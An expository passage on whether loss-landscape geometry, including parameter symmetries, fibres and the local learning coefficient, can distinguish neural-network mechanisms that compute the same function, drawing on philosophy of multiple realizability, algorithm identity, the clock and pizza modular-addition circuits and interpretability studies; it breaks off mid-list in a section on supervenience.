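# Whether loss geometry can distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function

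## Function, loss and local geometry

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. The loss measures how far off the outputs are. Each setting of the parameters has a loss, so the loss forms a landscape over the space of all settings, and "loss geometry" means the shape of that landscape.

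Two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal means. For example, one might add numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up the answers in a stored table. A system's mechanism is the organised parts and operations that produce its outputs, though philosophers dispute how finely to distinguish mechanisms. The loss landscape may have a different shape around each network, in which case the shape could tell the mechanisms apart. However, the loss depends only on a network's outputs, which counts against this idea. Weighing these points requires some care about what "the shape around a network" means.

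### From parameters to loss

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to show most of what matters. Each of its h hidden units multiplies the input x by an incoming weight w, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed curve σ. The output is a weighted sum over the units:

f_θ(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_hσ(w_hx + b_h) + c

The vector θ lists all the network's weights and biases. A network with one input, one output and h hidden units has 3h + 1 of them, so ten hidden units give a point in a 31-dimensional space. Common choices for σ are tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. Larger networks stack such layers. The parameter-function map takes each θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those parameters.

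The data distribution gives the probability of each input x occurring with its correct answer y. The loss L(θ) is the average, over that distribution, of some measure of the gap between f_θ(x) and y. In practice a training set of n examples stands in for the distribution, and L_n(θ) is the average over those examples. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form and requires that the loss contain no extra term that depends directly on the parameters, such as a penalty on large weights.

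Under that condition, the loss depends on θ only through the outputs on inputs that the distribution can produce. We call these outputs the function on the data. Two settings of θ with the same function on the data have the same loss, even if they compute that function differently. The converse is false, because two classifiers can each misclassify one example in a hundred but get different examples wrong.

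### Fibres

The parameter-function map is many-to-one. The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that compute it, and Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, write the fibre through θ as {η : f_η = f_θ}. This definition requires agreement on every input. Requiring agreement only on the data gives a set that is at least as large and sometimes much larger. Suppose that every input in the data lies between 0 and 1 and that one unit computes ReLU(x − 2). The unit outputs zero on all the data, so changing its outgoing weight affects the network's output only for inputs above 2. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, treat agreement on all inputs as the strictest of several definitions of equivalence.

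The most familiar source of equivalent settings is the order of the hidden units. Exchanging two units along with their weights and biases only reorders the terms in the sum above. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. In tanh networks, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight together also leaves its contribution unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, these two operations generate the whole fibre of any irreducible setting, meaning one whose function no network with fewer hidden units could compute. With three units that makes 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent settings, all of them isolated points. Almost every setting is irreducible. The exceptions are the subject of Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, and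 they fall under four conditions:

- A unit has outgoing weight zero. It is unused, and its incoming weight and bias can take any values.
- A unit has incoming weight zero. Its output is a constant, which one can trade off against the output bias c.
- Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias. They are duplicates, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
- Two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. Only the difference of their outgoing weights matters.

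In each case the fibre contains whole lines or planes of settings. Farrugia-Roberts shows that the fibre of such a reducible setting is connected. A path of straight segments joins any two of its members, and the function stays the same along the path. Seven segments are enough when half of the units would suffice for the function. A random draw would almost surely miss these settings, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training is not a random draw and may tend to reach solutions that need fewer units.

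Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Each unit whose weights are not all zero therefore has a continuous curve of equivalent settings, and Nurisso and colleagues point out that the loss is constant along this curve. For a layer of d₁ units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d₁! orderings and d₁ independent scaling factors.

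Do reordering and rescaling exhaust the ReLU case? Nearly, for one hidden layer. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that they make up the whole fibre for a dense set of settings (arbitrarily close to any setting lies one of these), and that, once unused and duplicated units are out of the way, a single further class remains. It comes from the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan's example is a pair of networks with three hidden units and inputs x and y:

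σ(x + y − 2) + σ(−x − 1) + σ(−y − 1) − 6

σ(2 − x − y) + σ(x + 1) + σ(y + 1) − 10

The two networks give the same output for every input. At x = y = 0 both give −6, though all three units are off in the upper network and on in the lower one.

Depth can add further equivalences. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct ReLU networks in which every pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, has no equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling, but the whole network does. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of a function computed by both a network with one hidden layer and a network with two. These networks are points in different parameter spaces, so no single fibre contains both. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have equivalent parameter settings. The output of their attention layers depends on the query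 and key weight matrices only through their product. Zhao and colleagues note that one of these matrices can therefore be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the output, as long as the other is adjusted to compensate.

Some of these equivalences hold across the whole parameter space. Exchanging units 1 and 2 preserves the function at every setting, and so does rescaling a particular ReLU unit by a factor of 3. A smooth invertible map of parameter space that leaves every computed function unchanged is a symmetry of the model. Such a map carries the landscape around one setting exactly onto the landscape around another, so local shape cannot distinguish the two settings. Shifting weight between duplicated units, however, preserves the function only at settings where the duplicates exist. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear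 Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues cancelling groups, in which several units share their incoming weights and their outgoing weights add up to zero. These groups are local in the same way.

### The germ, and a number that summarises it

The loss is constant along a fibre, so loss geometry can distinguish two of its members only by how the loss rises as the parameters move slightly off the fibre.

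The local geometry of the loss at a setting θ₀ is its behaviour in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of θ₀, which mathematicians call its germ. Two functions have the same germ at a point if they agree on some neighbourhood of it. For example, w² has the same germ at zero as any function that equals w² for |w| < 0.001, whatever its values further out. Germs at two different settings are usually compared by a looser standard, which counts them as equivalent if a smooth invertible change of coordinates turns one into the other.

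The loss at θ₀ depends only on the function that θ₀ computes, but the germ at θ₀ also depends on the functions that neighbouring settings compute. Those functions can be quite different for two settings in the same fibre, so equal loss alone does not determine whether their germs match.

A germ is an unwieldy object, and most of the literature works with a summary of it from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews. Let θ₀ be a local minimum of the loss, and write K(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ₀) for the excess loss. Draw a small ball around θ₀ and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings inside it whose excess loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero this volume follows the law

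V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, a whole number of at least 1, is its multiplicity. Watanabe measures volume with a probability density over settings instead of plain volume, but a smooth density that is positive near θ₀ affects only c. He also assumes that L is analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point. The kink in ReLU breaks that assumption, so ReLU networks need a separate argument.

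Examples with one parameter w show how λ depends on the loss. If K(w) = w², the near-optimal settings form the interval from −√ε to √ε, which has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If w has no effect on the loss, every setting in the ball is near-optimal however small ε is, so λ = 0. The numbers below use the interval from −1 to 1 as the ball.

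| Excess loss K(w) | Near-optimal length at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Near-optimal length at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A lower λ means that the volume of parameter settings with loss below a threshold shrinks more slowly as the threshold falls. The quartic loss arises easily in a network. If a model multiplies its input by w and the right answer is always zero, the squared error is proportional to w². If it multiplies by the same w twice, the error is proportional to w⁴.

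Several parameters combine simply when the loss splits into separate terms. Suppose that, in suitable coordinates, K is a sum of r squares and some higher even powers s_j^(2a_j), and that any remaining coordinates have no effect. Then

λ = r/2 + Σ 1/(2a_j)

and m = 1. To see why, note that keeping the sum below ε forces each squared coordinate to within √ε of zero and each s_j to within ε^(1/(2a_j)). The near-optimal region therefore fits inside a box with those sides, and it contains a slightly smaller box of the same proportions, so its volume scales as the product of the sides and the exponents add. Watanabe lists the same additivity as a general property of λ for losses over separate groups of parameters. With five parameters and K = x₁² + x₂² + s⁴, two of the parameters are idle and λ = 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Five ordinary squares would have given 2.5.

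In a model with d parameters, λ is at most d/2, and it equals d/2 when the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum. λ is lower when the minimum is degenerate, meaning that the parameters can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. Fibres are one source of degeneracy. If the fibre through θ₀ contains a smooth k-dimensional sheet, and the loss rises no faster than the square of the distance from that sheet, then λ is at most (d − k)/2. A network of ten ReLU units with one input and one output has 31 parameters and ten independent rescalings, which lower the upper bound on λ from 15.5 to 10.5. Reorderings and sign flips do not lower it, because they only produce distant copies of the same point. Fibres do not account for all degeneracy. For example, the loss w⁴ has a single isolated minimum, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2.

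The rule for sums fails when parameters multiply each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through the case K(a, b) = a²b², with a and b each between −1 and 1. This is the loss of a model that computes abx when the right answer is always zero, given inputs of unit mean square. The minimum is a cross made of the two axes. The near-optimal region surrounds this cross and has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is 1/2, as it would be for b² alone, but the logarithm makes m = 2. The region has 5.6 times the area that b² alone would give at ε = 10⁻⁴, and about ten times at ε = 10⁻⁸. Away from the centre of the cross, m is 1 again. Near a = 1, b = 0, for instance, a² is close to 1 and the loss behaves like b².

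For the general case, Watanabe uses a theorem of Hironaka in algebraic geometry, which guarantees a change of variables θ = g(u) that turns K into a single product u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) in each patch. The change multiplies volume by a factor that also behaves like a product, u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For a²b², no change of variables is necessary, both ratios are 1/2, and m = 2. For x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv turns K into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. The factor 1 + v² stays positive, so it doesn't affect λ. The ratio for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with r/2 for r = 2.

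### Why a Bayesian learner ends up at low λ

λ has statistical consequences as well as geometric ones. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability density over parameter settings, and reweights it by how well each setting accounts for n observed examples. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, as it is for language models, the reweighting factor is exp(−nL_n(θ)), and the reweighted density is the posterior. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the total weight, that is, of the prior times this factor summed over all settings. Watanabe's central result is its behaviour for large n:

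F_n = nL_n(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

The logarithm of n follows from the volume law. A setting with excess loss K is weighted by roughly exp(−nK), which is negligible once K is much larger than 1/n. The settings that contribute are therefore mainly those with excess loss below about 1/n, and their volume is V(1/n), or roughly n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of that is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The full proof must also handle random fluctuations in the sample. For this, Watanabe needs a bound on the variance of the log-probability ratios, which holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

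Since the theorem applies to any suitable bounded region, one can apply it to a small ball around each of several optimal settings, and Levine states it in this local form. Take two settings A and B in the same fibre. They have the same function on the data, so L_n is identical for both on every sample, and the leading terms cancel exactly. The ratio of posterior weight near A to posterior weight near B is then

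n^(λ_B − λ_A) × (log n)^(m_A − m_B) × a factor that stays bounded

If λ is 1/2 lower at A, A's advantage grows tenfold for every hundredfold increase in data. Constants such as the prior density near each setting can outweigh this advantage until n is large enough, but they do not grow with n.

When A and B have different losses, which one gets more posterior weight can depend on the number of examples. If A fits worse than B by 0.001 per example and has a λ lower by 5, then at 10,000 examples the worse fit raises A's free energy by 10 relative to B's and the lower λ reduces it by about 46, so A has most of the weight. At 100,000 examples the increase is 100 and the reduction about 58, so B has most of the weight. As the number of examples grows, λ determines which setting is favored only if the settings fit equally well. Watanabe also shows that the posterior's average loss on new data exceeds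 the best possible loss by about λ/n, so lower λ goes with better prediction from the same number of examples.

All of this concerns the Bayesian posterior. Experiments are needed to tell whether gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains real networks, behaves similarly.

### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

A smooth change of parameter coordinates does not change any function that the model can compute, but it can change the curvature of the loss, which is its second derivative. For example, the loss K = w² has second derivative 2. Substituting w = 10u gives K = 100u², which has second derivative 200.

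Real networks contain this effect already. Multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weight and bias by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10, and the function is the same, but the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outgoing weight is now 100 times as large. One can make it as large as one likes by moving along the fibre. How sharp a minimum looks, in raw numbers, is therefore partly an accident of scale. (The number of independent directions with non-zero curvature at a minimum does survive, and it is the r in the rule above.)

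λ and m come through intact. Near any point, a smooth map with a smooth inverse stretches or shrinks volume by a factor that lies between two positive constants. In the example, the near-optimal interval shrinks from 2√ε to 0.2√ε. That alters c in the volume law, while the exponent stays at 1/2.

The smooth inverse is essential. The map w = u³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. It turns the loss w² into u⁶, which gives λ = 1/6 if volume is measured as plain length in u. If the original volume is kept, the stretching factor 3u² supplies h = 2, and λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2 as before. Watanabe's claim that λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates assumes that the original volume is kept. If a designer instead adopts u as the parameter and treats equal lengths in u as equally large changes, the model computes the same functions, but λ at zero is 1/6.

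## Multiple realizability: one function, several mechanisms

Two parameter settings in the same fibre compute the same function. Whether they also use the same mechanism depends on how much two mechanisms must differ before they count as two, and there is no agreed rule for that. Philosophers of mind have argued over a version of this problem since the 1960s. They ask whether one kind of mental state can have many physical realizations. (A physical state realizes a mental one if a creature is in the mental state by being in the physical one.)

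### Putnam's claim and Fodor's disjunction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, as an objection to the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ a great deal. Multiple realizability is the claim that such variety is possible, and multiple realization is the claim that it actually occurs. The distinction also applies to neural networks, because training reaches only some of the parameter settings in a function's fibre, the set of all settings that compute that function.

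Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that multiple realizability is an obstacle to deriving the laws of psychology from those of physics. The derivation would need "bridge laws" that pair each psychological term with a physical one. If pain has many realizations, the physical side of its bridge law is a long disjunction of this octopus state, or that bird state, or that human state, and so on. Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a disjunction would be a kind in any physical science or appear in any of its laws. He still accepted that each occurrence of pain is a physical event.

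A fibre is a disjunction of this sort, and one can sometimes write it out. An irreducible tanh network with three hidden units has 48 parameter settings that compute the same function, but they don't support Fodor's argument, because swapping hidden units and flipping signs turns any one of them into the others. His argument needs disjuncts that have little in common except the function, so how they differ matters more than how many there are.

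### Which differences count

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a physical difference between two objects makes them different realizations only if it bears on how they perform their function. By this standard, two corkscrews that differ only in colour are the same realization. So are a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, because both metals have the properties needed to pull a cork.

By Shapiro's criterion, exchanging two hidden units does not produce a new realization, because only their order changes. The exchange is also a symmetry of the model, so loss geometry does not distinguish the two arrangements either.

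Comparing a lookup table with a rule is a harder test. One machine could add numbers from 0 to 99 by storing all 10,000 answers, and another could add digit by digit, using a table of 100 digit sums and a rule for carrying. Their outputs are identical on every pair, but errors affect them differently. A wrong entry in the large table spoils one sum, while a wrong entry for 7 + 5 in the small table spoils 199, because those digits can line up in the units column, the tens column or both. This difference bears on how the machines add, so it passes Shapiro's test.

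Shapiro doubted that such cases help defenders of multiple realizability. If two things share most of the properties that matter for the function, he argued, they are not distinct realizations. If they share few, few laws are true of both, and those are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Jaegwon Kim had made a similar argument in 1992. He held that sciences sort things by their causal powers, and that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If the realizing states differ in their powers, pain in general is not a proper scientific kind, although human pain might be one. Colin Klein (2008) gave an example from materials science. Few if any discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass, so "brittle things" is a poor category for generalising.

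Kim's argument suggests a practical test of whether findings about one realization carry over to another. After a swap of hidden units, every finding carries over once the units are renamed. Some findings about the adding machines do not carry over. Someone who had studied only the large table would expect one fault to spoil one answer, but one fault in the carrying machine spoils 199.

In 2012 Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned the corkscrew argument into explicit criteria. Two things are multiple realizations only if they are "differently the same", meaning that the features that set them apart must be among those that make them the same kind of thing. Camera eyes and compound eyes with different light-sensitive pigments fail this test. Both do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but a finer description shows that they respond to different ranges of light and so don't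 do the same thing. Shapiro and Polger also required the mechanisms to differ more than the functions do. They concluded that multiple realization is fairly rare, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists their 2016 book among works questioning whether it is as widespread as philosophers had assumed.

The adding machines pass these tests. They differ in how they store sums and carry digits, the same processes that make each machine an adder, and their outputs are identical on all 10,000 pairs. Biology rarely offers such a clear case. Shapiro discussed an experiment in which researchers rerouted nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but worse than normal ones, so it is debatable whether their brains realized the same function as normal ferrets' brains. For neural networks,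 algebra can show that two networks compute exactly the same function, as it does for the pair of ReLU networks in which the same input switches all the units on in one network and all of them off in the other.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that loosely similar states in different species count as the same, but describe brains finely, so that any small difference counts. They claimed that mental kinds and brain kinds match across species if we describe both at the same grain. They cited vision research, where scientists rely on mechanisms common to different species. Ken Aizawa replied in 2009 that multiple realization does not rule out comparing the brains of different species.

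The point about grain applies to the adding machines too. Given 100 + 23, the carrying machine can continue to a third column, but the table has no entry, so at that finer grain the two machines have different functions. For brains, it is unclear which grain of function is right. For a trained network, the loss determines the grain of function, because it depends only on the network's outputs for inputs that the data distribution can produce. The grain of the mechanism remains an open question. If every weight in its exact place is part of the mechanism, swapping hidden units changes the mechanism. If a mechanism is anything that turns pairs of numbers into their sums, the table and the carrying rule are the same mechanism.

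In a widely used definition from 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. This definition sensibly counts the adding machines as different mechanisms, because they have different parts that do different things. It also counts a network with swapped units as the same mechanism, because the entities, activities and connections are unchanged. But it does not set the level of detail, since one can describe carrying as one activity or as a dozen.

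Biologists use "degeneracy" to mean the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, and Carrie Figdor (2010) appealed to it in defending multiple realization. The word can cause confusion here because the degeneracy of a loss minimum concerns directions in which parameters can change with little effect on the loss.

### When two algorithms are the same

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with algorithms. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries the algorithm out. The two adding machines compute the same thing with different algorithms. Swapping hidden units changes, at most, where the computer stores their numbers. But Marr's levels do not include a test for whether two algorithms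 are the same.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argued that no precise test can capture the ordinary notion of two algorithms being the same, and that the answer depends on the purpose. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder, while the version closer to Euclid's text subtracts repeatedly. For 21 and 6, the first takes two divisions and the second four subtractions, and both give 3. Most mathematicians would call either one the Euclidean algorithm, but the difference matters to someone whose processor can subtract and not divide.

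They also argued that even one person with one fixed purpose may not have a consistent notion of sameness. In their example, a decision tree asks six yes-or-no questions in turn from a set of 63 possible questions, with each answer determining the next question. A lookup table reads all 63 answers at once and finds the result among 2⁶³ cases. Programs in between read the first k answers together, consult a table with 2^k cases, and ask the remaining questions one at a time. Going from k to k + 1 looks like a bookkeeping change, but 62 such changes lead from the tree to the table, which one can reasonably regard as a different algorithm.

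Addition allows a similar progression. For numbers up to 99, adding with carries in base 2 uses a table of four digit sums and works through seven columns. Base 10 uses 100 digit sums and two columns, and base 100 uses 10,000 digit sums and a single column, which is the lookup table. No step from one base to the next looks like a change from calculating to looking up. If methods in neighbouring bases always count as the same algorithm but the first and last methods do not, then being the same algorithm is not a transitive relation, so it cannot sort programs into separate classes.

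Settings can be classed together if they have equal λ, or if their germs match after a change of coordinates. If Blass and colleagues are right, neither classification can coincide with the ordinary notion of the same algorithm. At best, it can agree with a sharper notion that suits some purpose. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes one such notion. It defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, and it counts two differently written programs for the identity function on true and false as the same algorithm.

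Swapping hidden units in a network amounts to renaming variables in a program. Renaming seems to leave a program the same, but Blass and colleagues note that a variable name as long as *War and Peace* could crash the software that has to read it. Swapping units can matter too, when someone merges two networks by averaging their weights. The network ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives 4 at x = 2, and so does the copy with its two units exchanged, but averaging their weights produces a network that gives 4.5.

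### The clock and the pizza

The best-known example of different mechanisms in trained networks comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 59. About a third of the one-layer networks, and a smaller share of the deeper ones, represent each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The paper concentrates on these circular networks. Each usually has several circles, and the numbers go round each circle at a different rate, called its frequency. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59.

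The clock procedure adds the two angles. On a twelve-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so the sum is at 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention layers can do.

The pizza procedure takes the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. The formula cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2), and a matching one for sines, imply that this midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. On a clock face, 10 + 3 and 4 + 9 both equal 1. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way out from the centre, and the midpoint of 4 and 9 is directly opposite, at 195°. All pairs with the same sum therefore fall into one pair of opposite slices, and doubling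 the angle merges the two slices and gives the answer. Absolute values are enough for the doubling, because |cos t| − |sin t| has the same peaks and zeros as cos 2t. Two ReLU units can produce an absolute value.

The network gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and chooses the highest. The clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza's score is this multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the distance from the centre to the midpoint of a and b. This factor is small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza cannot distinguish their sums. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 the factor falls to 0.027 for numbers 29 apart. The networks compensate by using several circles whose factors are small for different pairs.

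Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which cannot multiply its inputs in the attention layer.

| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity (1 means that the scores respond equally to a small change in either number's vector) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance (0 means that the right answer's score depends only on a − b) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
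| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

They also varied an "attention rate" between these extremes. One-layer circular networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the rate rose, and wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Some networks in between may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

The intact networks in the table answer every pair correctly, but they compute different functions on the data when their scores are counted, as they are in the loss. Training turns the scores into probabilities and penalises low probability on the right answer. The pizza's extra factor changes those probabilities, so the two networks usually differ in loss too. Their architectures also differ, so no single fibre contains both. Clock and pizza are therefore a poor test of whether loss geometry can distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function.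 The case resembles Shapiro and Polger's two kinds of eye. The function is the same if only the chosen answer counts, and the mechanism may also look the same at a comparably coarse grain, but both differ if the scores count.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue for the coarse description. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. They argue that each unit in a trained network becomes active on a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle and include the answer. Each circle narrows the possibilities differently, and together they identify one number.

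McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. Their bound gives six frequencies for modulus 59 and nine for modulus 590, if the right answer is to lead all others by at least a quarter of the maximum score with probability one half. In experiments on clocks, pizzas and plain feedforward networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. In the first layer of nearly all of these networks, simple sine waves fitted the units' inputs well, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated terms. McCracken and colleagues regard clock and pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, just as breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, can be written with a linked list or a queue.

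Whether that makes them the same algorithm depends on what one wants to predict. The law about frequencies covers both and is not dull, so Shapiro's complaint about shared generalisations does not apply here. But predictions about damage do not carry over from one network to the other. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Kim's test therefore separates clock from pizza when the predictions are about damage.

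Some of the same researchers later made a stronger claim, about which circuits networks learn rather than the level at which to describe them. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock circuit does not arise naturally in training. They examined the inputs to the first layer of ReLU units, including those in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and released. In both clock and pizza networks, these inputs form a flat disc, as the pizza procedure predicts, and two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also recorded which input pairs activate each unit most, over 703 trained networks (703 of each architecture, according to their appendix). By one statistical distance, these patterns differed by 0.024 between networks with constant and ordinary attention, and by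 0.097 and 0.124 between each of these and a network that simply adds the two vectors.

This is good evidence that the networks are more alike than their names suggest, but it does not by itself remove the differences in the table. The disc describes activations on the 3,481 input pairs. Gradient symmetricity describes how the scores would respond if a number's vector moved slightly, a change that no input pair produces. A network can therefore have both the disc and asymmetric gradients, and the dispute is partly about whether a mechanism includes what the network would do if altered slightly.

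### One network, many explanations

The comparisons so far have assumed that each network has one mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption. It examines whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, allow only one explanation per network. An explanation in this field consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs.

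They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they did this in two ways, which correspond to the two strategies researchers use in practice.

- In the circuit-first search, they ran every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output on its own, with everything else removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. There were 535.8 readings per subnetwork on average, or 45,543 in all.
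- In the algorithm-first search, they began with a logical formula for XOR and looked for groups of units that carry its intermediate values. To check a match, they altered those units and tested whether the output changed as the formula predicts. Formulas of the depth that this network allows provide 56 ways to write XOR. Méloux and colleagues tried only two and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

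As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. These are undercounts, since the circuit-first search skipped the denser subnetworks. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

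Méloux and colleagues saw the same problem in a larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Some of this abundance of explanations probably comes from weak standards. Suppose a network contains two redundant subnetworks, each sufficient alone. Both pass the circuit test, but an explanation that names only one is wrong about the intact network, which runs both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also consider the view that uniqueness is unnecessary, as long as an explanation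 predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions.

Loss geometry alone cannot choose among these explanations. The XOR network is one parameter setting, and the loss has the same germ there under all 45,543 explanations. If a germ corresponds to a mechanism, it must be a mechanism in a sense that does not depend on which explanation one chooses.

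## Supervenience: does the geometry follow from the function alone?

The local geometry of the loss around a network might depend on the network's function, its mechanism, or something else. Philosophers call this kind of dependence "supervenience". Properties A supervene on properties B if two things cannot differ in A without also differing in B.

Donald Davidson brought the word "supervenience" into the philosophy of mind in 1970. He suggested that two events alike in every physical respect cannot differ in any mental respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco painting down to the position of every molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because these supervene on the molecules, but its price can differ because price also depends on who painted the canvas.

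### What a supervenience claim leaves open

Supervenience is weaker than identity. As Bennett (2025) points out in *Supervenience*, a circle's area and radius supervene on each other, but an area is not a length. Supervenience can also run in only one direction. For example, the loss supervenes on the function's values on the data, but those values do not supervene on the loss.

Supervenience also doesn't explain anything. Jaegwon Kim, who did much to define the term, called it a "surface" relation that reports "a pattern of property variation", in a passage quoted in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*. Bennett's example is that the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today. Because 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be false, its truth cannot change without a change of shirt. Similarly, if every setting of a model has λ = d/2, then λ is constant, so it supervenes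 on the function but also on the day of the week when someone trained the network.

Kim distinguished weak supervenience, which compares things within one possible world, from strong supervenience, which also compares things in different worlds. For neural networks, a "world" can be a model together with its data distribution and its measure of error. Two parameter settings that compute the same function on the data are guaranteed to have the same loss only if they are in the same world. For example, a network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 0 if the right answer is always 0, but 1 if the right answer is always 1. So the loss supervenes strongly on the function and the task together, but only weakly on the function alone.

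Four supervenience claims are easy to run together here:

- The value of the loss supervenes on the function on the data.
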